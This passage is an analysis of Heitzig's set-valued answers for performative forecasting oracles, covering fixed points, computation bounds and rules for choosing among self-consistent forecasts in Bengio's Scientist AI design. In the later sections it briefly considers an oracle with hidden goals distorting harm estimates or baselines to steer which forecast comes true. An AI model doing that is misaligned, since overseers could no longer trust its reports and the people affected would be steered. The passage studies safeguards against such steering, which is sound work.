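Heitzig's paper is a preprint, first posted in June 2026 and revised since. He states that an AI assistant helped produce the text. The paper's basic results are short enough to check by hand.

- The answer contains the baseline. The empty set is a subset of C⊥, so f(∅) belongs to F(C⊥), which equals C⊥. For the same reason, the answer is never empty.
- If the question is not performative, the answer is the ordinary probability. In that case f(C) is the same number q for every C, including the empty set, so F(C) = {q} whatever C is, and {q} is the only fixed point.
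- The oracle reports [0, 1] only when it has to. C⊥ lies inside every strongly self-consistent set, so it can equal [0, 1] only if no smaller set is strongly self-consistent.

The second result does not work in reverse, so a reader who gets a single number can't conclude that the forecast has no influence. Since F({a}) = {a, g(a)}, the least set answer is a single number exactly when the baseline is self-consistent. If the bank's baseline were 0.6, the newspaper would print only 0.6, even though other announcements would greatly change the probability of a run.

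Heitzig's objection that counterfactual oracles rely on a false premise may also apply to answering with a set. Every set includes the baseline, which is the probability for the case in which the oracle did not answer, even though anyone who has read the set knows that it did.

Suppose a dam will fail with probability 0.9 if nobody publishes an estimate, but any published estimate makes the owners repair the dam, which lowers the probability to 0.05. Then 0.05 is the only self-consistent number, and a forecaster who announces it is right. The least set answer is {0.05, 0.9}. Including 0.9 is useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if the owners ignored the report, but 0.05 alone is a better forecast for people who have read it.

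Heitzig needs the baseline. If F left out the empty subset, F(∅) would be empty, so the smallest fixed point would be the empty set, and the oracle could not answer any question.

### A case worked by hand

Imagine a back road that drivers never use unless a traffic service mentions it, so the baseline probability of a jam is 0. If every number the service publishes is below 0.5, drivers pour onto the road and it jams. If any number is 0.5 or higher, they keep away and it stays clear. For every set C that isn't empty,

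f(C) = 1 if max C < 0.5, and f(C) = 0 otherwise.

(If an infinite set has no largest member, its least upper bound replaces max C.) For single numbers, this is the extreme jump described earlier, where no announcement can come true.

To find the least set answer, start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly. The empty set has only itself as a subset, so the first application gives {f(∅)} = {0}. The subsets of {0} are ∅ and {0}, which lead to 0 and 1, so the second gives {0, 1}. For the third, there are four subsets to check:

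| Readers adopt | Highest number | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 |
| {0} | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 |
| {0, 1} | 1 | 0 |

The results are again 0 and 1, so F({0, 1}) = {0, 1} and the procedure stops.

It stops at the least fixed point because every stage lies inside every strongly self-consistent set. The empty set lies inside any such set C, and if a stage lies inside C, then applying F to it gives a set inside F(C), which is C. The stages don't always come to an end. For the bank with cautious depositors, they produce 0.2, then 0.158, then about 0.129, and so on towards 0.1, so Heitzig has to add a way of taking limits.

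The answer {0, 1} is informative because it rules out every probability in between. Depending on how drivers read the report, the road will certainly jam or certainly stay clear. If the service publishes {0, 1} and drivers take the report as it stands, they see the 1 and keep away, so the road stays clear. The service can work this out in advance but can't add it to the report, because telling drivers that the road would be clear would amount to answering {0}, and the road would jam.

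An oracle that knows f also knows f(C⊥), the exact probability that will result if people read its report at face value. It leaves this number out because publishing it would change the probability, so the set does not express ignorance.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

The title of Heitzig's paper calls the answers unbiased, and he distinguishes three senses of the word. The least set answer is unbiased in two of them.

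It is agency-neutral, meaning that the oracle selects nothing. Once the reactions are given, the rule determines the answer, and his safety argument depends on this property. People still have to choose the rule, which is a separate matter.

It is also value-symmetric: it favours neither high nor low probabilities. Some fixed rules lack this property, such as the rule of always choosing the smallest self-consistent number. The numbers from 0 to 1, ordered by size, also form a complete lattice, and Tarski applied his theorem to functions on such an interval. An increasing reaction function therefore always has a smallest self-consistent number, even if it jumps. Suppose a run has probability 0.1 when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.9 when it is 0.5 or higher. This function jumps upwards across the diagonal, whereas the student's jumps downwards, and both 0.1 and 0.9 are correct if announced.

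An oracle could therefore always announce the smallest self-consistent number. This rule would leave it no discretion, and here it would give a run a probability of 0.1. But if someone asked how likely it was that the bank would not have a run, the rule would again give 0.1, which implies a 0.9 probability of a run. Whether the bank survived would depend on how the question was worded. The least set answer does not depend on the wording, because replacing every p by 1 − p does not change which sets contain which others. If the oracle would report {0.1, 0.3} for a run, it would report {0.7, 0.9} for no run.

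An even-handed answer would have to contain every self-consistent number, and the least set answer may not. Take the same jump from 0.1 to 0.9, with cautious depositors who react to the highest number. If the baseline is 0.1, then F({0.1}) = {0.1}, so the newspaper prints 0.1, and readers never learn that 0.9 would also have come true. If the baseline is 0.9, the newspaper prints 0.9.

In that second case, the bank very probably fails, although an announcement of 0.1 would have been equally true and would have lowered the probability of a run by 0.8. The oracle follows a rule that ties its answer to what would have happened anyway, rather than choosing the outcome, so it does not prevent the failure of a bank already in trouble. Heitzig's even-handed set answer, C*, is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. Here it would contain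 both 0.1 and 0.9, whichever was the baseline.

### Reporting every possible reaction

A much simpler way to leave the oracle no choice is to have it report every probability that could result from any answer. Heitzig calls this set J. It consists of f(C), the reaction to C, for every subset C of [0, 1]. J meets the weak condition because f(J) is one of these reactions. It also contains every strongly self-consistent set, because each member of such a set is a reaction to some answer.

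J is so wide that it is nearly useless. For the bank with cautious depositors, it extends from about 0.081 to 0.946, so a depositor would learn only that a run is neither certain nor impossible.

J isn't even stable. Once the newspaper has printed J, nobody will react to a number outside it, such as 0 or 1. The reactions to numbers inside it run only from about 0.093 to 0.926, so the ends of J can no longer come true. Printing the narrower range narrows it again, and the successive ranges approach the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which is the greatest strongly self-consistent set (Heitzig's C⊤). The least set answer lies entirely between 0.1 and 0.2.

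All of these sets come from fixed rules, and none depends on how the question is worded, so the absence of choice is not a reason to prefer the smallest one. Heitzig argues for it because it is the most precise answer that readers cannot falsify by narrowing it. He leaves open whether precision or even-handedness better defines a canonical answer.

### Where the idea comes from

Heitzig says that others had used the same order theory to study equilibria. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied it to supermodular games, in which each player wants to do more of something when the other players do more of it, such as withdrawing money from a shaky bank. Such games have a smallest and a largest equilibrium, which in the bank example are the ones with the fewest and the most withdrawals. But Milgrom and Roberts ordered actions, so a rule that picked the smallest equilibrium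 would favour a particular outcome. Heitzig avoids this by ordering sets of probabilities.

Heitzig refers to the statistician Peter Walley for the sets. Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is a standard work on reporting a range when evidence is too thin for one number. Heitzig's sets are wide because the probability depends on which part of the answer people adopt, not because evidence is thin. His oracle reports a set even if it knows exactly how people would react to every answer, so more data about the bank would not shrink the set to a point.

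Philosophers reached a similar combination of sets and fixed points by studying sentences that refer to their own probability. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her confidence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and she can't hide how confident she is. If she knows this and her confidence is below 1/2, she should be certain that she will be promoted, and if it is 1/2 or more, she should be certain that she won't. Her confidence affects the promotion in the same way that the service's forecast affects the jam on the back road when the service publishes a single number.

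The sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2" raises the same problem. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, deals with it by extending Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. She starts with a set of possible worlds in which no sentence counts as true or false. At each stage, she settles the sentences whose truth follows from what earlier stages settled.

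Suppose that at some stage a sentence is true in worlds with a total probability of 1/3, false in worlds with another 1/3, and unsettled in the rest. Its probability will end up between 1/3 and 2/3. The claim that it is at least 0.3 is already true, the claim that it is at least 0.7 is already false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 is still unsettled. Later stages settle more sentences but never reverse one, so her operator is isotone and has a fixed point. Some sentences remain unsettled at the fixed point, and these have only a range of probabilities. At the least fixed point, the sentence about its own probability has the full range from 0 to 1.

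Heitzig does not cite this work, and his construction runs in the opposite direction. Campbell-Moore starts with every probability completely open and narrows the ranges as she settles more sentences. Her least fixed point settles as few sentences as possible, so its ranges are as wide as they can be. Heitzig starts with an empty set and adds numbers only when some reaction produces them, so his least fixed point is as narrow as it can be. He therefore gets only the numbers 0 and 1 for the back road, while her method gives the whole range from 0 to 1 for the corresponding sentence.

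In a later chapter of her thesis, Campbell-Moore comes closer to his kind of answer by representing an agent's beliefs as a set of probability functions. A theory that allows such imprecise probabilities can be extended to sentences about their own probability, while the usual theory with exact numbers cannot be extended directly. She presents this as a new argument for imprecise probabilities.

Bowen (2021), in the thesis *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, calls a case of this kind the Probabilistic Liar and argues that a rational agent should instead suspend judgment. Alice could perhaps do that, but when an oracle gives no answer, the event has its baseline probability. On the back road this does no harm, since both silence and the answer {0, 1} keep the road clear. For the dam, though, silence would leave the probability of failure at 0.9.

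## Sets for several outcomes, and computation in finitely many steps

Heitzig extends his construction to forecasts with several outcomes and to any statistic, meaning any number or list of numbers calculated from a probability distribution. If a traffic service forecasts which of three roads out of town will be the busiest, a single forecast is a list of three probabilities, and a set-valued answer is a set of such lists. If someone wants only the mean of a price, the answer is a set of possible means.

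### What carries over

The reaction f(C) is now the distribution, or the value of the statistic, that would result if the oracle announced C. F(C) is again the set of reactions to every subset of C. The proof that a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists used only inclusion and intersection, so it works for sets of any objects. The least set answer still contains the baseline, and it is still a single item if the forecast has no influence. The even-handed answer also exists. None of this requires the statistic to be continuous or bounded.

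Those conditions matter when the oracle computes the answer in stages, starting from the empty set. Heitzig restricts answers to closed sets, which contain the limits of their convergent sequences. He proves that the stages then converge to the least set answer if the distribution responds continuously to the announced set and the statistic is continuous and bounded.

The median, for example, is not a continuous statistic. Suppose wheat will sell for either $4 or $7. If the chance of $4 rises from 49% to 51%, the mean falls by six cents, but the median drops from $7 to $4. With jumps like this, the limit of the stages may not be a fixed point, and the oracle may have to start again from the limit, possibly infinitely often.

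When a statistic is unbounded, there may be no bounded interval that contains every reaction. Suppose buyers hoard wheat when they hear a high forecast, so that announcing P makes the price 2P. From a baseline of $4, the successive reactions are $8, $16, $32 and so on, without limit. Heitzig guarantees that an answer exists by including the whole space of values as the largest permitted set, but that answer gives a reader no information about the price.

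### Filling in the mixtures

Many writers, including Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, use "credal set" only for closed convex sets of distributions. Heitzig adopts the same restriction for questions with several outcomes, partly because it removes the isolated points that an unrestricted answer can contain. After collecting the reactions, the oracle adds all their mixtures, which gives their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them.

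This loses information. For the back road, the answer {0, 1} becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, and for the dam, {0.05, 0.9} becomes the whole interval from 0.05 to 0.9. Readers still can't falsify a convex answer by narrowing it to a smaller convex set, but the answer may now contain probabilities that no way of narrowing it would produce.

### Following the baseline

The convex answer is simple to describe if readers react only to the centre of the set they adopt and the reaction T to a single list is affine. An affine reaction preserves mixtures, so if the service announces a half-and-half mixture of two lists, the result is a half-and-half mixture of the reactions to each.

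In that case the least convex answer is the closed convex hull of the baseline's orbit,

a, T(a), T(T(a)), …

Every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline a. Readers may narrow the set to a alone, so it must also contain T(a) and, by the same reasoning, every later item in the orbit a, T(a), T(T(a)), and so on. The hull of these items needs no further additions, because T maps any mixture of them to a mixture of later ones.

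Take the three roads, A, B and C. Suppose that when the service raises one road's probability, some drivers move to the next road, from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A. If it announces the list (p, q, r), the true probabilities become

(0.2 + 0.4r, 0.2 + 0.4p, 0.2 + 0.4q).

With no forecast, road A would be the busiest with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1.

| Item in the orbit | Road A | Road B | Road C |
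|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| First reaction | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| Second reaction | 0.312 | 0.296 | 0.392 |
| Third reaction | 0.357 | 0.325 | 0.318 |

The third reaction is a mixture of 16% of the baseline, 24% of the first reaction and 60% of the second, so it lies inside the triangle with those three lists as corners. The fourth reaction is the same mixture of the first, second and third, so it lies inside too, as does every later reaction. The answer is exactly this triangle, so the service can stop.

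The triangle gives road A a probability between 0.24 and 0.7, road B between 0.2 and 0.48, and road C between 0.1 and 0.392. It also shows how the three probabilities are related, which separate ranges would not. For example, road B can have probability 0.2 only if road A has 0.7.

This orbit spirals toward the only self-consistent list, which gives each road a third. Each reaction rotates the displacement from that list by a third of a turn and shrinks it to 40% of its length. The rotation and shrinking depend on the eigenvalues of T, the factors by which it multiplies displacements in certain directions. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces a spiral. In Heitzig's example of a spiral, each step makes only about a fourteenth of a turn.

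His second example has eigenvalues of −0.7 and 0.7. At each step, the displacement from the self-consistent list switches sides in one direction and stays on the same side in the other. After two steps, both displacements have shrunk to 49%, so every second item lies on the straight line from the baseline to the self-consistent list. The others lie on the line from the first reaction to that list. The hull is again a triangle, but its third corner is the self-consistent list, which the orbit approaches without reaching. Heitzig's appendix says that orbits with a negative eigenvalue close after finitely many steps, which is true of an orbit that moves back and forth along a single line but not of this example. In the wheat example where announcing P makes the price 9 − 0.5P, the baseline of $4 leads to $7 and then to $5.50. Since $5.50 lies between the first two prices, the answer is every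 price from $4 to $7.

In the third example, the eigenvalues are 0.63 and 0.52. Both are positive, so the orbit curves toward the self-consistent list without circling it. Every item in the orbit is a new corner of the hull, so the hull is a thin lens with infinitely many corners. If the curve is straight, the lens flattens to a line from the baseline to the self-consistent list.

The affine case is convenient but leaves out the problem that led Heitzig to use sets. If an affine reaction has two self-consistent lists, every mixture of them is self-consistent too, so it can't have separate fixed points like the bank's 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. On the three roads, the only self-consistent list gives each road a third, so a forecaster limited to a single list would announce that one and be right. The set-valued answer would also include the baseline and many other lists.

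### Rounding outwards

The lens has infinitely many corners, and even a single interval may take infinitely many steps to reach its final width. An oracle therefore needs a finite list of permitted answers to reply after finitely many steps.

For one probability, it can report intervals whose ends have two decimal places, rounding outwards at each step. For the bank with cautious depositors, whose unrounded stages approach 0.1 without ever reaching it, the rounded intervals are

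[0.20, 0.20], [0.15, 0.20], [0.12, 0.20], [0.10, 0.20],

and the next step changes nothing. Rounding a given interval in this way moves each end by less than 0.01.

The natural extension to several numbers, which permits every polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or cube) with corners on a grid, could make rounding outwards ambiguous. There might be no smallest permitted set containing the reactions, because the intersection of two permitted shapes may not be permitted. For example, in one square of the grid, the triangles below the two diagonals have all their corners on the grid, but they overlap in a smaller triangle with a corner at the square's centre, which is off the grid.

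Heitzig fixes the directions of the faces instead of the positions of the corners. An answer about d numbers between 0 and 1 is a region in a d-dimensional cube. Each permitted face is the boundary of a condition

z₁x₁ + … + z_d x_d ≤ c,

where z₁ to z_d are whole numbers from −k to k, not all zero, and the offset c is a multiple of 1/k between −dk and dk. The permitted answers are all the shapes that combinations of these conditions cut out of the cube. To round a set outwards, the oracle moves a face in from outside in each direction until it touches the set, then moves it back out to the nearest permitted offset.

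The fixed directions come from software that checks other programs. In *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming*, Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna used such shapes, called template polyhedra, because they could carry out the basic operations by linear programming. *Abstract Acceleration of General Linear Loops* (2013) notes that template polyhedra form a complete lattice. Heitzig's grid of offsets makes the family finite as well.

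### What the error bound covers

Heitzig proves that when a convex set is rounded, no point of the rounded set lies more than 3d/k from the original set. Rounding can tilt a face, because the face may have to use a direction up to √d/k away from the ideal one. Over a cube whose diagonal is √d, this tilt adds at most 2d/k to the error. Rounding the offsets adds at most √d/k. The total is at most 3d/k, so k = 300d keeps the error within 0.01.

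The computed answer always contains the exact convex one, so it may be wider than the exact answer but is never more precise. Because the oracle rounds only outwards, any permitted set that passes the rounded test (no way of narrowing the set leads outside it) also passes the exact test. The exact answer lies inside every set that passes the exact test, including the computed one.

The computed answer can be a set that is far too wide. Heitzig writes that his finite family makes the answers "computable to within ε", but the error bound applies to rounding a given set once. The bound also guarantees that the computed answer is nearly self-consistent, meaning that the exact operator maps it to a set at most 3d/k away. It doesn't limit how far the computed answer can be from the exact least answer, because errors from successive steps can build up.

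This can happen in the bank example if the unstable fixed point is 0.605 instead of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.602. The baseline is still in the basin of 0.1, so the exact interval is [0.1, 0.602]. With two decimal places, the first interval is [0.60, 0.61], whose upper end is above 0.605. Announcing 0.61 raises the probability of a run slightly above 0.61, which rounds up to 0.62, and the upper end keeps rising this way until it reaches 0.90. The oracle reports [0.10, 0.90], which is strongly self-consistent but almost 0.3 wider than the least answer.

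### Terminating and being practical

Each permitted shape corresponds to a list with one offset for each direction. If a shape grows, at least one of these offsets moves outwards by at least 1/k, and none moves back. There are (2k + 1)^d − 1 directions, and each offset can move at most 2dk² times. The computation therefore stops after at most

((2k + 1)^d − 1) × 2dk² + 1

steps. The table gives this bound for an error of 0.01.

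| Numbers in the answer (d) | k | Directions | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 108,000,001 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,442,400 | about 2.1 × 10¹² |
| 3 | 900 | about 5.8 × 10⁹ | about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

A forecast for the three roads needs only two probabilities, since the third follows from them. At a million steps per second, the bounds correspond to 108 seconds, 24 days and 900 years.

These are worst cases, and the bound for one probability is extremely loose. The general scheme counts 600 directions for an interval, which has only two ends, because it treats 1, 2 and 3 as different directions though they point the same way. An interval whose ends have two decimal places can widen at most 100 times once it contains a number. The interval for the original bank stopped after three widenings.

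The number of steps also leaves out the work within each step, when the oracle has to consider every sub-answer that readers might adopt. If readers could adopt any selection from the 101 probabilities with two decimal places, the oracle would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sub-answers to consider. If they could adopt only intervals whose endpoints have two decimal places, it would have 5,151. If they could adopt any convex subset, it would have infinitely many, so it couldn't finish even one step by checking them individually and would need some other way to find the extreme reactions.

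Assumptions about readers can remove most of this work. Under Heitzig's no-overshoot condition, announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual numbers. If the reaction function is also increasing, the oracle has to check only the two ends of each interval. The calculation for the original bank needed the reactions to only four numbers. If the reaction is an affine function of the centre, the oracle has to check only the corners.

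Even then, a rising reaction can require a long search. Suppose every forecast in whole percentage points either comes true or turns out one point too low, and the baseline is 0. The least interval answer runs from 0 to the first number that comes true, and the oracle can't be sure which number that is without checking all the lower ones. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues use a map like this in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) to prove that finding a least fixed point among N ordered values can take a number of checks proportional to N. Each extra decimal place then makes the search about ten times longer.

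Finding just one fixed point can be much faster. In the same example, the oracle could try 50%, move to the upper half if that forecast turned out too low, and find a number that comes true within about seven checks. This search also becomes harder with more dimensions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* that no method can keep the number of checks polynomial in both the number of dimensions and the number of digits. Even a faster search would be a poor substitute here, because when there are several fixed points, the one it finds depends on where it looks first.

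## Who or what should choose among self-consistent answers

A search for a self-consistent forecast may end at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where it starts, so the starting point can determine whether the bank fails. A forecaster could instead pick the number that leads to the better outcome, or publish a set of numbers without choosing one. The four approaches differ most in how they handle this choice.

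### Starting from the baseline

The simplest rule is to start from the baseline, correct it repeatedly on paper until it settles, and publish the result. For a bank with a baseline of 0.2, the result is 0.1.

An oracle that follows this rule doesn't use its choice of fixed point to pursue a goal such as making the world more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules (Supplementary material)* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a game to contrast such an oracle with one that maximises its score. One player announces a forecast p and earns more the closer it is to a second number, q. The other player announces q and earns more the closer it is to g(p), the probability that results from announcing p. If both move at once, the equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing only her own number, are exactly the fixed points, p = q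 = g(p). If the first player moves first and knows that the second will respond, she exploits that response by exaggerating, like the forecasters described earlier. A stop-gradient in effect makes the moves simultaneous.

The bank has three equilibria, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the starting point determines which one is announced. The baseline is a natural starting point because it is what an honest forecaster believes before she considers the effect of publishing. But if a bank's baseline is just above 0.6, its depositors could reasonably ask why so small a margin should ruin them when a forecast of 0.1 would have been just as accurate.

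### Choosing the least harmful forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues write that if an oracle does think about its influence, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones, and that one has to hope good ones exist. They also suggest consulting an oracle only when there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. This removes the need to choose among forecasts, but someone has to check beforehand that the question meets both conditions.

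Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the Scaffold, the code that decides what the Scientist AI releases. They require "explicit, audited criteria" for every selection the Scaffold makes, including the choice among several fixed points. The criteria they accept are:

- measures computed on fixed data, such as the Predictor's training objective
- calibration on the training data
- how closely a candidate forecast matches the probability it would produce
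- fixed sets of evaluation tests
- safety measures based on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, such as preferring the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of a specified harmful event

Most of these cannot distinguish between the bank's three forecasts. The training objective and calibration measure the quality of the Predictor, which doesn't depend on which number the Scaffold releases. All three forecasts exactly match the probabilities they produce. A set of tests could compare whole rules for releasing forecasts, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. Predicted harm distinguishes between the three, and if the harmful event is a run, the Scaffold publishes 0.1.

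Unlike always announcing the smallest self-consistent number, this rule doesn't give opposite results for "run" and "no run", because the harmful event is the same however someone words the question. The Scaffold would answer 0.1 for "run" and 0.9 for "no run", and the bank would probably survive either way. The rule also takes results into account, so it addresses the problem in Perdomo's example of accurate forecasts with undesirable results.

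The weakness of the harm criterion is that somebody has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that people should make this decision, call it very difficult, and don't try to resolve it. They add that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation might amount to solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people want. They argue that an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes because it affects only the safety check and their analysis of the system, not the Predictor's training. But when the Scaffold also uses the definition to choose among fixed points, the definition helps determine which forecast comes true. Many questions also involve no agreed harm. If each of two election forecasts would come true if published, the criterion either fails to separate them or favours a candidate.

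### Publishing a set instead

Heitzig offers his least set answer as a way to break the Scaffold's ties without judging outcomes. He concedes that it doesn't fit the existing design, because the Scaffold releases one output and his rule produces a set.

The least set answer is simple to find if the oracle may report only intervals, the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and the no-overshoot condition holds. Heitzig proves that the answer is then the interval from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches, starting from the baseline. The interval must contain the baseline and every later correction. Because the reaction never falls, the corrections move in one direction and cannot pass a fixed point.

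For a bank with a baseline of 0.2, the newspaper would print [0.1, 0.2]. The argument for this answer is that the newspaper has selected nothing, and the range stays correct however depositors narrow it. The even-handed interval, [0.1, 0.9], contains all three self-consistent numbers, so readers learn about every forecast that would have come true, including those that repeated correction from the baseline would never reach. Heitzig calls the choice between the two answers "a real modelling decision".

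The choice can have large effects. If depositors are cautious and react to the highest number they read, the probability of a run is 0.158 when the newspaper publishes [0.1, 0.2] and 0.9 when it publishes [0.1, 0.9]. The newspaper would make a fairly safe bank very likely to fail by treating all the self-consistent forecasts alike.

The founder's startup shows how the rules compare. Its self-consistent forecasts of success are 0.1, 0.8 (unstable) and 0.9. The table compares two startups that differ only in their baselines. After a single forecast of p, each startup's chance of success is

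g(p) = p − (25/36)(1 + 3p)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The calculation assumes that everyone takes the answer at face value and reacts to the midpoint of the published range as if it were a single forecast.

| Rule | Answer if baseline is 0.79 | Chance of success | Answer if baseline is 0.81 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | none | 0.79 | none | 0.81 |
| Correct from the baseline | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
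| Choose the best outcome | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Least interval | [0.10, 0.79] | 0.35 | [0.81, 0.90] | 0.86 |
| Even-handed interval | [0.10, 0.90] | 0.42 | [0.10, 0.90] | 0.42 |

Without a forecast, the two startups' chances of success would differ by only 0.02. The difference grows to 0.80 if the oracle corrects from the baseline, and to about 0.5 if it reports the least interval. The even-handed interval removes the difference but roughly halves both startups' chances. A founder with a baseline chance of 0.79 is better off not asking for a forecast, unless the oracle chooses the best outcome.

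### What the designers still have to choose

The objections in the rest of this section are this text's own analysis, and do not come from a published critique of Heitzig's paper.

Heitzig claims that his rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose. That is true only after people have made at least three choices to complete the rule, and each choice can change what happens to the startup.

They have to choose between the least and the even-handed answer. With a baseline of 0.81, this choice changes the chance of success from 0.86 to 0.42.

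They also have to choose which sets the oracle may report. Suppose they allow only intervals whose ends are multiples of 0.25, perhaps because people find such answers easier to read. With a baseline of 0.81, the calculation starts from [0.75, 1]. But announcing 0.75 gives the startup a 0.739 chance of success, which lies outside that interval, so the lower end has to move to 0.5. Announcing 0.5 gives a chance of 0.417, which moves the lower end to 0.25, and one more step moves it to 0. The oracle therefore reports [0, 1], which contains no information, although without rounding its answer would have been clear and encouraging. The chance of success is again 0.42.

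Finally, the designers have to decide what counts as no answer. Heitzig says the empty answer, which determines the baseline, may be read as a refusal to answer, which is different from never having been asked. Suppose the startup would succeed with probability 0.81 if nobody had consulted the oracle, but with probability 0.79 if investors heard that the oracle had declined to comment, because some of them would take this as a bad sign. The least interval is [0.81, 0.90] if no answer means that nobody asked, and [0.10, 0.79] if it means that the oracle refused. In the Scientist AI, withholding a forecast can trigger a fallback procedure, so the designers' choice of fallback would also affect the baseline.

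The founder can exploit this too if she knows the rule, by putting off her question until good news has lifted the baseline above 0.80.

Heitzig can reply that designers would make all three choices openly, before anyone asked a question, and would apply them to every question alike. His safety argument requires only that the oracle has nothing to select when it answers. This answers the charge that the rule merely hides the oracle's discretion. But the Scaffold's designers can say the same about choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm. They can specify the harm in advance, publish the code that compares the candidates, and leave the Predictor nothing to select. Heitzig describes the Scaffold's criteria as written down in advance, although the requirement is only that they be explicit and audited.

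The remaining difference is that Heitzig's rule ignores which outcome is better. He sees this as protection against an oracle with hidden goals, since a Predictor that wanted a particular outcome could distort its estimates of harm. But his rule also depends on estimates. A Predictor that understated the baseline by only 0.02 would change the founder's answer from [0.81, 0.90] to [0.10, 0.79].

### A fixed rule that gives one number

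A designer could also use the rule at the start of this section, which is to correct from the baseline and publish the limit. Like Heitzig's rule, it leaves no room for discretion and favours neither high nor low probabilities. If someone asks about "no run" instead of "run", the baseline, every corrected forecast and the published number all change from p to 1 − p. For the bank, the rule gives 0.1, which is more precise than [0.1, 0.2] and exactly true if depositors believe it.

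Heitzig doesn't discuss this rule as a rival, but he rejects a similar one, reporting the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. If a startup's baseline is 0.6 and the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, the oracle would report [0.6, 0.9]. But 0.6 is in the basin of 0.1, and if people settle on 0.6, the chance of success becomes 0.54, which lies outside the interval. Heitzig objects that such an answer need not be self-consistent and has an end point that repeated correction would never reach. He adds that the answer jumps when the baseline crosses the midpoint between the two stable points, though nothing about people's reactions changes there, and that choosing it serves some outside objective.

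Publishing the limit of the corrections avoids all of these complaints. The limit is self-consistent, the corrections lead to it, and it jumps only at the threshold between basins. Choosing it requires no objective beyond truth. Under the conditions of Heitzig's theorem, it is the far end of his interval.

Defenders of the set can make two replies. The first is that the set also covers people who ignore or narrow the answer. If the newspaper prints 0.1 and every depositor ignores it, a run has probability 0.2, so 0.1 is wrong but [0.1, 0.2] is still right. But depositors can't tell from the set which number applies in which case. The newspaper could make this clearer by printing "0.1, or 0.2 if everyone ignores this forecast". It would have to work out the effect of that sentence separately, since depositors might react to it differently than to 0.1 alone.

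The other reply is stronger. The corrections may never settle, and there may be no self-consistent number for them to settle on. In the earlier example, a student's chance of graduating is 0.8 with the school's help and 0.65 without it, and she gets help only if her forecast is below 0.7. If she gets no help when there is no forecast, her baseline is 0.65, and the corrections alternate between 0.65 and 0.8 for ever. The least set answer is {0.65, 0.8}, which is right whether the counsellors act on the lower number, the higher one, or neither. The best single forecast is 0.7, but her chance of graduating is never 0.7.

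### When there is nothing to choose

If a question has only one self-consistent number, an oracle that must report such a number already has no choice to make. The set answer still includes the baseline, as it did for the dam whose owners repair it once they read any forecast.

With the reaction g(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6) from the discussion of scoring rules and a baseline of 0.3, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. The least interval is [0.3, 0.6], and if people react to its midpoint, the event has probability 0.555. A reader of the interval learns only that the probability lies in a range 0.3 wide, although the oracle could have forecast 0.6 and been exactly right. Heitzig's argument about discretion gives no reason to accept this loss, but his other argument does, because the single number would be wrong if people ignored it.

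Designers could combine the rules by having the oracle publish the self-consistent number if there is exactly one and a set otherwise. They could fix this in advance too, and it would give the dam's owners 0.05 and the student {0.65, 0.8}. The oracle would then have to count the fixed points correctly, which is easy to get wrong. If the bank's reaction were lower by 0.023 at every forecast, its two upper fixed points would disappear. A small error in estimating the depositors' reactions could therefore make the oracle report one number when there were really three.

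### Whether to believe something for its effects

Philosophers have asked a related question about what someone should believe when the truth depends on what they believe. Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) examines such cases and compares theories of what to believe in them. Her work inspired the example of Alice and her insecure boss. Oesterheld and colleagues note that people knowingly adopt false beliefs in some of Greaves's cases, but that these cases involve beliefs about several things at once.

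In a banking example with that structure, an analyst knows that a small bank failed this morning. Depositors at ten other banks can tell from her face how confident she is that it failed, and this affects whether they start a run. If she is certain of the failure, each of the ten banks has an even chance of a run. If she is certain that no bank failed, none of them has a run.

Under the quadratic scoring rule, if she believes the truth, she gets 1 for the small bank and expects 0.5 for each of the other ten, an expected total of 6. If she convinces herself that nothing happened, she gets −1 for the small bank but 1 for each of the other ten, because her false belief makes her right about them. Her total is then 9.

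Under an evidential theory, she should compare how accurate she would expect to be with each set of beliefs, so she should deny the failure. Under a causal theory of the kind Greaves calls deliberational, she should hold the facts and probabilities fixed, ask which beliefs fit them best, and revise her beliefs until they stop changing. She then believes in the failure and gives each of the other banks a probability of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues connect these theories to forecasting. Their simultaneous game has the same solutions as the causal theory, and the evidential theory corresponds to choosing the forecast with the highest expected score.

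Most people would side with the causal theory here, since the analyst knows that the bank failed. But in the original bank example, the causal theory accepts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 alike. The objection to the evidential theory is that it lets someone give up a known truth to get a better result elsewhere. A newspaper that prints 0.1 because it wants the bank to survive gives up no truth, because 0.1 will be true, so anything wrong with its choice must be something other than dishonesty.

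### Steering or responsible advice

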